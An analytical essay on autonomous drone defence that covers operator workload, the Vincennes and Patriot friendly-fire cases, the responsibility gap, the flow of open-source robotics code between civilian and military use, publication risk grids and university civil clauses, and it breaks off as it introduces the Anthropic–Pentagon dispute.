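In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from one to seven. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell below its level for an unchanged swarm when eight drones were added, and improved when eight were removed. After small decreases, workload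 ratings tended to stay high, as if people were still recovering from the larger swarm.

This suggests that an operator may perform worst just as a second wave appears, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small and spotting a missing drone is very different from deciding whether to shoot one down. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could do most of this monitoring anyway.

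A much larger field exercise, run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested whether one person could direct a hundred robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) concludes that one person can. The commander completed the missions, although an algorithm that estimated workload from five components often put the commander's workload above the overload threshold. Commanders chose a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments rather than steering individual vehicles, a role that Oregon State University's account compares to a quarterback's in American football. Choosing a play doesn't involve checking a hundred targets, however, and none of these experiments measured how many wrong engagements a person catches when asked to approve dozens.

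### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once. The crew was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport which military aircraft also used.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's accounts.

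| | Data tapes | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A civilian code throughout | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing, and nearly 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, and later given as 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | Later given as 445 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had left the device that reads transponders pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds, so it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. After he announced an F-14, others seem to have fitted later information to that belief, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". One man repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without looking at his own display. Several of the crew remembered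 an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

An officer on the Vincennes told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat to his ship.

About seven minutes passed between the flight's detection and the impact. The captain knew of a possible threat for less than four of them, and he was concentrating on the boats. He practised "command by negation", under which subordinates carry on unless their commander overrules them, so he relied more on what they told him. Operators who can stop an automated weapon are in a similar position.

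The machine's data were right and the people were wrong, as supporters of automation can fairly point out. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Kahn and colleagues go further, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification, but this contradicts the inquiry. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. An operator had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" when it left the coast, and Crowe doubted that the crew would have acted differently without the F-14 report. A program that fired at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have destroyed the airliner.

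Hardly anyone on the American side was held accountable for the deaths. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action. A more senior general gave the captain's air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but Crowe advised withdrawing it and the defence secretary agreed. Both Fogarty and Crowe partly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The government had also given the public a false account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* lists Crowe's early statements that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, both of which the inquiry found wrong.

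### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews trusted the system too readily when it misidentified friendly aircraft. They shot down a British Tornado that the software had classified as a missile that homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have made sense against a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The transponder system for identifying friendly aircraft also worked very badly, and batteries had poor links to other units that could have corrected them.

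With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a tiny error rate was bound to cause some friendly fire, for the same reason that most alarms are false when attackers are rare. Two of the American batteries' 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Army considered this rate unacceptable, although 11 engagements are too few to estimate it precisely.

Hawley traces the causes back many years. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the Army did not cover it in operators' training. Crews practised fixed drills, and inexperienced soldiers often filled key positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also eroded officers' skill at keeping track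 of other air traffic.

The surveyed studies found little automation bias among experts doing work close to their usual work. Patriot crews were doing their real job, but key members often lacked the experience to count as experts. Their training had also taught them to defer to the machine, so doing so was not disobedience or neglect. Hawley and the Defense Science Board both recommended giving operators more control and training them to use it. In its public summary, the Board blames no individual, and Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much.

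The Army had in effect accepted that people were too slow to control the defence against a kind of attack that seldom came. A counter-drone system set up for a raid of 400 drones would pose the same danger to friendly helicopters on a quiet night. Its crew should be able to change the level of automation as the threat and friendly air traffic change, and should practise doing so.

More recent mistakes in drone defence are harder to learn from because there is no public record as detailed as the Vincennes's tapes. The German frigate that fired at an American drone in 2024 and the Danish soldiers who may have fired at a passenger plane in 2025 seem to have misidentified their targets, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the equipment contributed.

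### Who answers for a mistake

Under the fourth premise of the argument from speed, only the number of deaths matters. Sparrow objects that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He regards this responsibility as the least that soldiers owe their enemies, and points out that nobody could prosecute war crimes without it.

His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, for reasons of its own. He considers three candidates for blame:

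- The **programmers** may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target. If it learns from experience, they also can't predict or control all its choices.
- The **commander** gave the weapon its orders, but these only influence what it does. The more it really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.
- The **machine** can't be responsible unless people can punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires a capacity to suffer.

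He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to fully control but not mature enough to bear the responsibility themselves. He concludes that using these weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Others call the problem the *responsibility gap*. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens credit the term to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias.

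The dispute is over whether the people around the machine can be responsible for its errors. Few people on either side want to hold the machine itself responsible. Stanciuc (2026) used the line "You cannot hold a machine accountable" as a headline in *UN talks fail to agree rules for ‘killer robots’*.

Sparrow's argument applies only weakly to today's interceptors. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like artillery, whose users answer for shells that land in the wrong place. A learned policy that fails against hovering drones may surprise its developers, but it has no reasons of its own, and testers can estimate how often it fails. In a less famous but more relevant passage, Sparrow imagines a pilot who decides whether to fire using computer-generated icons that mark aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the icons are wrong. The operator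 who approves a drone as a target every five seconds is in nearly the same position.

Several philosophers reply that commanders remain responsible. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders do have control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. This is convincing for drone defence, because a commander decides whether to switch the system on, and where, for how long and against what to use it. It is less convincing when nobody has told the commander about a known fault, as may have happened with Patriot. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would share responsibility across the whole chain of command, where people of different ranks already share it. Those responsible could include whoever decided that one operator was enough for 50 drones. Dividing responsibility this way risks making each person's share so small that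 nobody is held accountable.

Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does, even without any other causal link to it. This consent partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, and a general whose career depended on the weapon's behaviour would have a strong reason to demand good tests. But agreeing to take the punishment isn't the same as being at fault, and the arrangement might let the people who made the mistake escape blame.

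Simpson and Müller responded to Sparrow in 2016 with a model based on tolerance levels for malfunction. They argue that some malfunctions could be permissible even in weapons that kill, depending on which risks it is acceptable to impose on people, and they consider who is responsible for regulation. If this model were applied to a counter-drone system, a regulator might tolerate one attack on a friendly aircraft per million friendly tracks (an invented figure). The developer would be responsible if the system exceeded that rate under the stated conditions, and a commander who used it under other conditions would be responsible if it did so there. The regulator would be responsible for having allowed the remaining errors.

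This is the most useful of the replies for drone defence, because it assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. It also fits the Patriot case, where developers, trainers and commanders had all made identifiable decisions that contributed to the deaths. It was hard to hold so many people to account for decisions spread over two decades. An approval button can make this harder, because investigators can blame only the operator who pressed it, even if others had designed the job so that nobody could do it properly.

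States can also take responsibility, at least financially. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Flight 655's Iranian victims, or about $213,000 per passenger, without admitting legal liability, according to the document archive The Black Vault. Sparrow thinks that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted, which the relatives can't learn from a payment.

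## What passes between military and civilian control systems

The programmers in Sparrow's argument know that they are building a weapon, but much of the software in today's military drones comes from people who wrote it for hobbyists or university laboratories. Some military researchers think their own work could also help civilians. People call such technology *dual-use*, a term with two meanings.

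In export control, a technology is dual-use if it has both civilian and military uses. In wider debates, the term covers anything made for a good or harmless purpose that somebody could use to do harm. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s applied it to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes.

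Islamic State's use of commercial drones fits both meanings, but many cases fit only one. Spying on a neighbour with a camera drone is harmful but not military. When a Ukrainian unit uses hobby software to fly drones against an invading army, the use is military, but few people outside Russia would call it misuse. Righetti and Boulanin adopt the wider meaning but accept that military use isn't necessarily harmful. The wider meaning also covers only changes from good uses to bad ones, so it excludes a weapon's controller that later protects an airport. The export-control meaning is therefore more useful for tracing what passes between armies and civilians.

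### What can move

The spread of a technology can involve very different kinds of transfer. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disasters, includes datasets, expertise and organisational routines among the things that move between humanitarian, police and military settings. What moves determines how much work the recipient still has to do.

| What moves | Example | What the recipient still has to do |
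|---|---|---|
| Ideas | A paper on training by self-play | Write and test a program |
| Code | A flight controller's source code | Adapt it to a new aircraft and task |
| Trained models | The weights of an interception policy | Test it on the new aircraft, and often retrain it |
| Data | Recordings of drone engines | Train a model and test it in the new setting |
| Hardware | A fast drone with a camera | Change what it carries |
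| Skilled people | An engineer who has built racing drones | Provide a problem, money and equipment |
| Habits of decision | Treating anyone who ignores a radio call as hostile | Nothing |

Trained flight policies probably transfer poorly between military and civilian systems, because their weights suit a particular aircraft and the opponents they trained against. General-purpose models transfer much more easily. Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that the American and Chinese militaries both use Meta's Llama language models, and expect something similar in robotics, because models that can control many kinds of robot reduce the engineering needed to misuse them.

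Decision-making habits transfer most easily and are also the hardest to notice, because nobody has to install them. An officer who leaves the army for the police can bring them to the new job.

### From hobbyists and laboratories to war

The Robot Operating System, or ROS, is free software that lets the parts of a robot exchange data, so that one laboratory's camera program can work with another's navigation program. Its developers originally intended it for civilian use. The US government has since openly developed a military version, ROS-M. The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes ROS-M as a way for trusted developers in government and industry to share and reuse ROS-compatible software for military robots. According to Robotics and Automation News (2021), this arrangement gave the Pentagon the benefits of open-source development while it kept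 tight control over the code.

It also made the Pentagon dependent on software that others maintained. ROS-M used the first generation of ROS, whose support was due to end in 2025, and the head of the robotics company Stratom called a joint move to the second generation "essential".

Betaflight has moved further from its original purpose. It runs on a small drone's flight controller, the circuit board that turns the pilot's stick movements into motor speeds. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* describes it as software for racing and freestyle flying, and counts 6,455 contributors. Ukrainian manufacturers now use it widely in drones that explode on impact, according to Righetti and Boulanin. A master sergeant in the Swedish Armed Forces, writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, reports that an "overwhelming majority" of Russian and Ukrainian drones rely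 on open-source software such as Betaflight.

The Swedish article also describes how one Russian group changed the safety functions of its drones. A hobby drone's motors normally stop within seconds of losing the radio link, which protects bystanders at races by limiting how far the drone can fly out of control. Ukrainian jamming crews exploited this kind of safety function by faking the pilot's signal to stop the motors in mid-air. The Russian group therefore made its drones stay up for longer without a link and removed the ability to stop the motors in flight. As a result, its own pilots couldn't switch off a drone once they had armed it, and some people were hurt.

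The author knows of at least 25 modified builds, not counting Ukrainian ones, and says that developers regularly updated about four of them during 2025. The group he describes sometimes issued updates every two weeks, apparently in response to reports from the front. Hobbyist contributors could not have tested the software in combat, so by then the military versions included knowledge that had not come from them.

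Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 relied on ArduPilot, a hobby autopilot, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, wrote that he had launched it from his basement 18 years earlier.

ROS, Betaflight and ArduPilot are solid evidence that civilian code is used in military machines. But they mostly connect a robot's parts, keep an aircraft stable or help it follow a route. In their standard forms, they don't decide what to attack.

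### From racing to interception

Learned control has a less direct connection to weapons. In 2023, Swift, a system from the University of Zurich and Intel, beat three world-class pilots at drone racing in a laboratory, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. Two years later, a drone from Delft University of Technology won an international race in Abu Dhabi on a course that its developers didn't control. The pilots it beat included three former world champions, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*.

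In their work on interception, Gavin and colleagues, whose lead author works for the French defence company Thales, cite superhuman drone racing as evidence that reinforcement learning can master agile flight. They note that racing gates stand still or move slowly, whereas a target tries to escape, and they trained new policies against an evader. The documented transfer from racing to interception is therefore limited to an idea, and the researchers had to do the remaining work themselves.

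A resemblance between two systems is even weaker evidence. Davide Scaramuzza, who leads the Zurich racing group, was shocked by a promotional film for Lanius, an exploding drone made by the Israeli company Elbit Systems. Lanius can find its way through narrow gaps in buildings and recognise people as targets. In Swissinfo's *Swiss researchers warn about autonomous weapons*, Scaramuzza says that Elbit uses "similar algorithms" to his, but that his laboratory has had no direct contact with the company. The film can't show whether Elbit's engineers read his papers, hired someone with the same training, or built independently on the same earlier research.

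Hardware raises the same problem. Swissinfo's *Swiss army uses drone technology. Should we worry?* describes ANYmal, a four-legged robot designed in Zurich for inspection and rescue. Its manufacturer forbids armed military use by contract, but the American company Ghost Robotics launched a similar robot carrying a sniper rifle. A manufacturer's contract therefore can't keep a type of machine out of war, though this example isn't evidence that anyone copied ANYmal.

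The US military research agency DARPA also financed a project by Scaramuzza's group, and the group entered a race series sponsored by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Scaramuzza says neither DARPA nor Lockheed Martin received any software. According to the University of Zurich's *AlphaPilot Challenge*, Lockheed Martin would have had to license the source code like any other customer. These limits help control the transfer of code, but they do not affect published papers or employees who change jobs, as Scaramuzza acknowledges.

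The American defence company Anduril encourages this movement of people with an autonomous drone race. The prizes are a share of $500,000 and a job at the company, according to the Drone Champions League's *AI Grand Prix*. Fortune (2026) covered the race as a new way of hiring. Troha (2026) reports in *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* that about 3,000 teams took part and that a group of graduate students and alumni from Georgia Tech came seventh in the virtual qualifying rounds. A job offer doesn't prove that anyone accepted it, but a company that hires this way can gain people with years of university training in autonomous flight without asking for any of the university's code.

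### What civilians have received

Civilians can clearly benefit from military technology, as they have from GPS, which began as a military system. It is much less clear whether they benefit from software that infers opponents' intentions or outmanoeuvres them.

Peltier and colleagues make the broadest claim, suggesting that software able to infer the behaviour of machines that do not communicate would help self-driving cars at junctions and when merging. It could also prevent collisions in regulated airspace and on crowded waterways, and help warehouse robots move safely among people.

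These hopes are reasonable, but they come from the introduction to a paper whose experiments include no cars, ships or warehouses. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used the classifier for any of the suggested purposes. It can only choose among four ways of attacking, so it has no category for a driver waiting at a junction, and developers would have to rebuild it with new categories and data. Only the general idea of predicting behaviour from movement would carry over, and developers of self-driving cars already had that idea.

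Peltier's method of provoking attackers into revealing their tactics is more original and might transfer better. For example, a car could edge forward at a junction to see whether another driver gives way. But the published planner chooses the movements that produce the most informative reactions, with no penalty for frightening people, so a car that used it unchanged would be dangerous.

The best-documented transfers out of the military are more modest. In 2020 the U.S. Army published Data DirectoR, a program that records data from robots during tests, for the ROS community to use. The Army uses it to test robotic combat vehicles. Here the military had adopted civilian software and then released an addition to it. Student teams have also used the Army's common robot software, which builds on ROS-M, in an annual contest for autonomous ground vehicles. The U.S. Army's *Annually released, government-owned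 autonomous software plays key role in student competition* points out that the contest's tasks resemble those of military ground robots, and an Army centre hosts it. Both transfers put code into civilian hands and probably help research and teaching, but neither involves interpreting an opponent's behaviour.

### Airports and disasters

Airport protection is a closer match for military interception, because the task is still to stop a drone. The Swiss company Skysec and a centre within Switzerland's defence procurement office have worked together since about 2021 on the Sentinel Catch, an interceptor that fires a net. In *Swiss Drone and Robotics Centre working with Skysec*, Rozouvan (2026) asked about airports, and the centre's representative called airport use a possibility. The Swiss Armed Forces, as the customer, will decide which uses they want, so civilian use is not yet settled.

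Some academic work on protecting airports proposes methods better suited to a battlefield. Anoruo and colleagues begin with the disruption of airports and damage to urban infrastructure, then propose ramming the intruding drones. A collision would scatter pieces of both aircraft over the runway or street below. Gavin and colleagues prefer a net for this reason, but they assume that the interceptor releases the net after catching a drone. The drone would then drop freely unless another device carried it or slowed its fall.

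The University of Luxembourg's *Collaborative drone swarms for airspace protection* (2025) describes research on swarms meant to help human operators intercept and contain hostile drones, or escort them away from sensitive areas. Reinforcement learning often combines goals into a single reward, which fixes the balance between them in advance. The Luxembourg researchers keep goals such as covering an area and saving battery power separate, so developers can see how much of one goal they give up for another. This could make a controller easier to adapt for an airport or an army, which would want different balances between speed and safety.

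So far, the group has worked in simulation and then with small drones in an indoor laboratory. It has produced academic publications and an open-source training environment that researchers use worldwide, but protecting airspace is still a goal. The university also belongs to a cyber research hub with Luxembourg's Directorate of Defence, so calling the work purely civilian or purely military would be artificial.

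Some developers work on military and disaster-response uses at the same time. STEADFAST, the Dutch project for which Longo wrote, is developing ways for people to supervise drone swarms in both. Longo accepts that drones can help rescuers search or assess damage in places they can't safely enter. The evidence for more ambitious uses is limited. Systems that judge from the air which casualties need help first are still mostly prototypes, often tested on small groups of healthy volunteers with simulated injuries. In one study that Longo cites, a drone's estimates of heart rate had an overall error of 14.3 beats a minute, and the method failed altogether in a third of recordings.

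### Four changes for a civilian task

Supporters of military research sometimes argue that a controller is just a tool that civilians can apply to other problems. Whether this works depends on how much has to change in the objective, the consequences of a false alarm, the presence of an enemy, and the proof of safety that a regulator demands. Wildfire fighting is a good test case because a defence company has tried it.

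In June 2026, Anduril took its autonomous aircraft to Alaska for the final of XPRIZE Wildfire, a contest with an $11 million purse. According to Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE*, organisers would light a fire somewhere within 1,000 square kilometres, and the machines had ten minutes to find it and put it out, with no pilot flying them there. A square of that size is about 32 kilometres across, farther than a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour could travel in ten minutes. The machines also had to leave decoy campfires and barbecues alone. Anduril was allowed three fires and missed the first two. It eventually received $2.2 million, but nobody won the grand prize.

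How much of its military software Anduril reused is unclear. The contest still shows what any converted controller would face.

The objective changes from stopping an attacker to putting out a fire, which affects the assignment rule as well as the cameras. Assigning interceptors relies on diminishing returns, but a second load of water can add more than the first. Suppose one load puts out a fire 20% of the time and two loads together put it out 90% of the time (invented figures). With two loads and two fires that would each do 10 units of damage, sending one load to each leaves an expected loss of 16, while sending both to the same fire leaves an expected loss of 11. Covering every target first, which worked so well for Allen's simulated defenders, would be a mistake here. Unlike a drone's warhead, a fire also grows while it is left unattended.

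A *false alarm* usually does less harm in civilian use. Water dropped on a campfire spoils a meal and might injure someone, but a missile fired at an airliner kills everyone aboard. If a wrong drop does 1 unit of harm and an ignored fire does 99, the earlier formula for when to shoot gives a threshold of only 1%, compared with 98.7% in the airliner example. A controller that kept a threshold meant for weapons would let most fires burn. In practice the right threshold is probably well above 1%, because a drone that has emptied its tank on a false alarm can't help with the next fire.

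Firefighting drones also have no enemy. A campfire may look like a wildfire, but nobody is trying to deceive the drones' cameras or jam their radio links. Much of what makes a military controller expensive is therefore wasted on them, and some of it may do harm. Self-play, for instance, left Gavin's pursuer poor at catching a stationary target. A firefighting drone instead needs a good model of wind, smoke and dry vegetation, which practice against an evader won't provide.

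Proof of safety may be the hardest part to transfer. In war, a commander can accept a risky system because the alternative is worse, and under the US directive the department's own officials approve the weapon. A fire service, by contrast, has to satisfy an outside regulator on behalf of people who never agreed to have drones overhead. In Alaska, even the packaging needed approval. Wildfire Quest, a team of Californian high-school students and professional drone companies, designed a capsule for its fire suppressant, but the Federal Aviation Administration didn't approve it. The team used vacuum-sealed bags instead, and later withdrew for reasons the organisers wouldn't give.

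To show with 95% confidence that a drone drops its load on people less than once in 10,000 flights, a developer relying on flight tests alone would need about 30,000 flights without such an accident. Military flights might not count, because they took place in different conditions and the records may be secret. Retraining the policy could also mean starting the count again.

Anduril's two misses don't prove much about its system, since they are compatible with a true detection rate as high as 84%. But the four changes suggest which parts of a military controller could carry over to civilian use. The aircraft, its stabilisation, its navigation and the links through which drones share what they see could stay much as they are. ROS and Betaflight, which moved in the other direction, into military use, work at the same level. The newer parts, which recognise an opponent's tactics and outfly it,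 are the least useful against a fire.

More of the trained policy could carry over to an airport, because the objective stays the same and an enemy may well be present. But a false alarm there could mean mistaking an airliner full of people for a threat, so the regulator has good reason to be strict.

### Policing and border control

Software that finds people could move into police work with much less effort. A rescue drone that spots survivors under trees after a flood can use the same camera and network to spot migrants under trees at a border. People at the border may be trying to hide, so training against evasive opponents becomes useful again. The main difference is what happens to the people the drone finds, which the software doesn't determine.

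Longo sees movement in both directions. Coercive equipment tested in exceptional circumstances can return as ordinary police equipment, and a system for mapping floods can end up supporting border surveillance. A category devised to find vulnerable people can also come to be used to mark them as a threat. Longo explicitly presents these as possible paths, not predictions. Because they come from a review of other people's arguments, they are a good reason to watch for such changes, but poor evidence of how often they happen.

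The harm from false alarms deserves more attention here than it gets. In war, soldiers may have to treat an unexplained approach as hostile, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they shot down an airliner by mistake. Police are supposed to start from the opposite assumption. Shooting down an airliner at least leads to an inquiry, but a person whom software wrongly marks as suspicious may never find out. In that case nobody corrects the error, and the system's record looks better than it is.

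Civilians also need protection from drones, and someone has to provide it in peacetime. The University of Luxembourg cites a recent case in Belgium, where an unauthorised aircraft threatened commercial flights and emergency services. Rozouvan reports that unidentified drones appeared at airports in several European countries in September 2025, and that the Danish prime minister called it a serious attack. Airports should not have to wait for the army each time this happens.

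This is a strong argument for equipping police to stop a drone near a runway, but a weak one for letting them watch the people underneath. A system that protects airspace can point its cameras upwards and keep only the tracks of aircraft. It can't avoid monitoring people entirely, because one of the best responses to a stray drone is to trace its radio link and talk to the pilot, who might be a saboteur or a journalist filming a protest. But an airport's defences don't need face recognition or months of stored street video for any of this, and a police force that asks for them probably wants them for something else.

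## Duties of researchers and AI suppliers

Armies and police forces can repurpose software only after someone publishes it or sells it to them. Researchers and companies can withhold their work or attach conditions to it. Roboticists have few rules to guide that choice. An AI company that insisted on its conditions in 2026 ended up in court with the US government.

### How open research adds to the risk

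Much of robotics depends on open-source code, including ROS and Betaflight, which both ended up in military machines. Righetti and Boulanin, a roboticist and an arms-control researcher, argued in January 2026 that such openness makes it easier to do harm with a robot. How much easier depends on what is released, since a theoretical paper leaves nearly all the engineering to the reader, while a tested and well-documented program may leave very little. Saboteurs can also exploit openness. Unknown people tried to put a backdoor into XZ Utils, software distributed with Linux. Somebody could corrupt a public dataset, for instance so that drone detectors trained on it overlook one model of drone.

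Governments regulate nuclear and biological research closely, including where scientists may do certain work and whether they may publish it. BioRxiv and medRxiv, which host unpublished papers in biology and medicine, also screen submissions for dangerous material. Righetti and Boulanin find nothing comparable in robotics. They think this matters because only a few states can build nuclear weapons, whereas any motivated person can make a crude mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts. But those designs and parts are already available, which limits what new rules could achieve.

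The easiest of the four proposals is education. Universities would teach the risks of misuse within ordinary robotics courses, because students can see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering. Another proposal is for researchers to assess the risks of their work before releasing it. Funders could require these assessments, journals could review them, and professional societies could give awards for good ones, which wouldn't need the whole field to agree on a standard.

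Limits on spreading high-risk material are more contentious. Professional societies would sort research into risk levels, and mainstream journals and conferences would refuse anything in the highest. Some code repositories would ask users to prove who they are and state what they want the code for, as companies that make DNA to order already do with their customers. Righetti and Boulanin accept that governments and companies could abuse such rules to close off research. They also suggest keeping a record of real cases of misuse, which would give later decisions some evidence to draw on.

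Finally, they want roboticists to agree on which uses are unacceptable and prohibit them in software licences. A developer could then deny updates to users who broke the terms, or sue them. This would work best against companies that need the updates and have a reputation to protect. It would do little to deter a militia that has already downloaded the code.

### Rating a public repository

Righetti and Boulanin suggest using a grid, a common risk-management tool, to decide how much caution a release needs. Researchers rate the likelihood of misuse and the severity of its consequences from 1 to 3 each, then multiply the two numbers.

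| | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low likelihood (1)** | 1, low risk | 2, low risk | 3, medium risk |
| **Medium likelihood (2)** | 2, low risk | 4, medium risk | 6, high risk |
| **High likelihood (3)** | 3, medium risk | 6, high risk | 9, high risk |

A low risk may need no action, a medium risk calls for measures to reduce it, and a high risk calls for drastic measures, which may include not publishing. The cells of the published grid label a score of 3 as medium and 6 as high, as above, but its key counts 3 as low and lists 6 under both medium and high.

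Suppose a university group wants to publish a simulated swarm defence. The repository contains the simulator, a trained defender and the attacker trained alongside it through self-play. The score depends on which misuse the group considers. The ratings here are illustrative.

| Possible misuse | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An armed group flies the trained attacker on real drones | 1 | 3 | 3 |
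| An army uses the simulator to plan raids that saturate a real defence | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| An army adapts the defender to protect its own troops | 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 |

The armed group gets a low likelihood rating because policies trained in simulation often do badly on real aircraft, and making them work takes skilled engineers. A reviewer who thought the group could hire such engineers might choose 2 instead of 1, which would double the score and move the release from medium to high risk. In the last row, severity depends on whose army uses the defender, and technical knowledge can't settle how to rate it. Many people would call it misuse if an invader used the defender to protect an advancing column, but not if the invaded country used it to protect its trenches.

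Multiplying the ratings also hides important differences, since an unlikely massacre and a frequent nuisance both score 3. The grid doesn't account for how much the release *adds* to the danger, which may be very little if similar simulators are already public. Righetti and Boulanin recommend involving people with different views and weighing the benefits separately. Reviewers can then use the grid to find where they disagree, but not to decide who is right.

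The group might publish everything except the trained attacker. That would stop people from downloading it, but anyone with the simulator and enough computing power could train another. Withholding the simulator too would be much more effective, but then nobody outside the group could check its results.

### The case for publishing

Righetti and Boulanin oppose a general closure of research, which they call "a very damaging response". One reason is reproducibility, because nearly every result on learned drone defence comes from a simulation, where small details can decide the outcome. Palmas's learned policy beat a hand-written rule whose printed formula seems to contain a mistake, and the public code lets anyone check whether the mistake affected the result. Because the recordings were public, Shulman could show that a reported ability to tell drone models apart was no better than guessing,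 so an army that bought a detector based on the original score would have got one that didn't work.

Outside scrutiny also helps with problems that insiders have come to tolerate. The US Army's own tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, yet the fault remained when the system shot down friendly jets in 2003. Independent researchers might have pressed harder for a repair, since they had no programme to keep on schedule. They can also attack a published defence in ways its developers didn't anticipate, which tests it much better than the scripted intruders used in most studies.

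Open research and software help weaker defenders most. The United States can pay for its own research on interception, but a small country or a regional airport usually can't. Ukrainian manufacturers could start from free flight software instead of writing their own. If researchers stopped publishing, the knowledge would stay with the largest armies and their contractors. A defence that only one side has can make an attack more tempting.

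A serious objection to publishing the exact policy that a working defence uses is that attackers could read it and practise against it. In Gavin and Bronz's simulations, for example, interceptors trained only against a scripted evader rarely caught a learned one. The objection is weaker for methods, test data and negative results. Righetti and Boulanin point out that researchers also have intermediate options, such as releasing work in stages or giving access only to trusted people. But somebody then has to decide whom to trust, and poorer defenders without the right contacts may miss out.

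### Universities that refuse military work

A *civil clause* commits a university or research institute to purely civilian and peaceful research. It restricts work according to its purpose, whereas the grid is used to assess how dangerous a release would be. More than 70 German universities and institutes have a civil clause, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). The first dates from 1946, when the occupying powers banned military research at the Technical University of Berlin because the university had helped develop the V2 rocket. The convention of CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, has a similar rule. CERN once ended talks with a possible partner after finding out that the partner worked on ballistic missiles.

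In 2024 Germany's Research and Innovation Expert Commission recommended that the government reconsider the strict separation of civilian and military research and end it where appropriate. According to Altmann and colleagues, who oppose the idea, the commission wanted more discoveries to pass between the two sectors. Bavaria passed a law the same year that pushes universities to cooperate with the army and rules out civil clauses.

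FONAS, an association of researchers who apply natural science and engineering to disarmament, defended the clauses in February 2025. It argued that without them, scientists bear sole responsibility for refusing military work, despite financial and career incentives to accept it. It also warned that funding dual-use projects deliberately creates grey areas, and that secrecy rules could exclude foreign colleagues.

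The warning about secrecy is the most persuasive, because secrecy also prevents the scrutiny that finds bad simulations and inflated scores. The commission is right that civilian ideas can help defence. But the idea of using reinforcement learning for agile interception came partly from published work on drone racing, which suggests that ideas can cross over without universities taking on military projects. It also shows that a clause can do little to prevent military use of civilian research, and mainly keeps a university's own staff and laboratories out of such work.

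A strict clause has a drawback when it rules out military work that would protect a city from drones. Germany can give that work to separate institutes, but a smaller country may not have any. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy has also warned that some clauses, depending on their wording and legal status, may conflict with the constitutional freedom of research. Supporters of the clauses reply that scientists aren't free either if a shortage of money forces them to accept military funding.

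### Anthropic's two restrictions

Companies can restrict military use through their terms of sale. The biggest test so far is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

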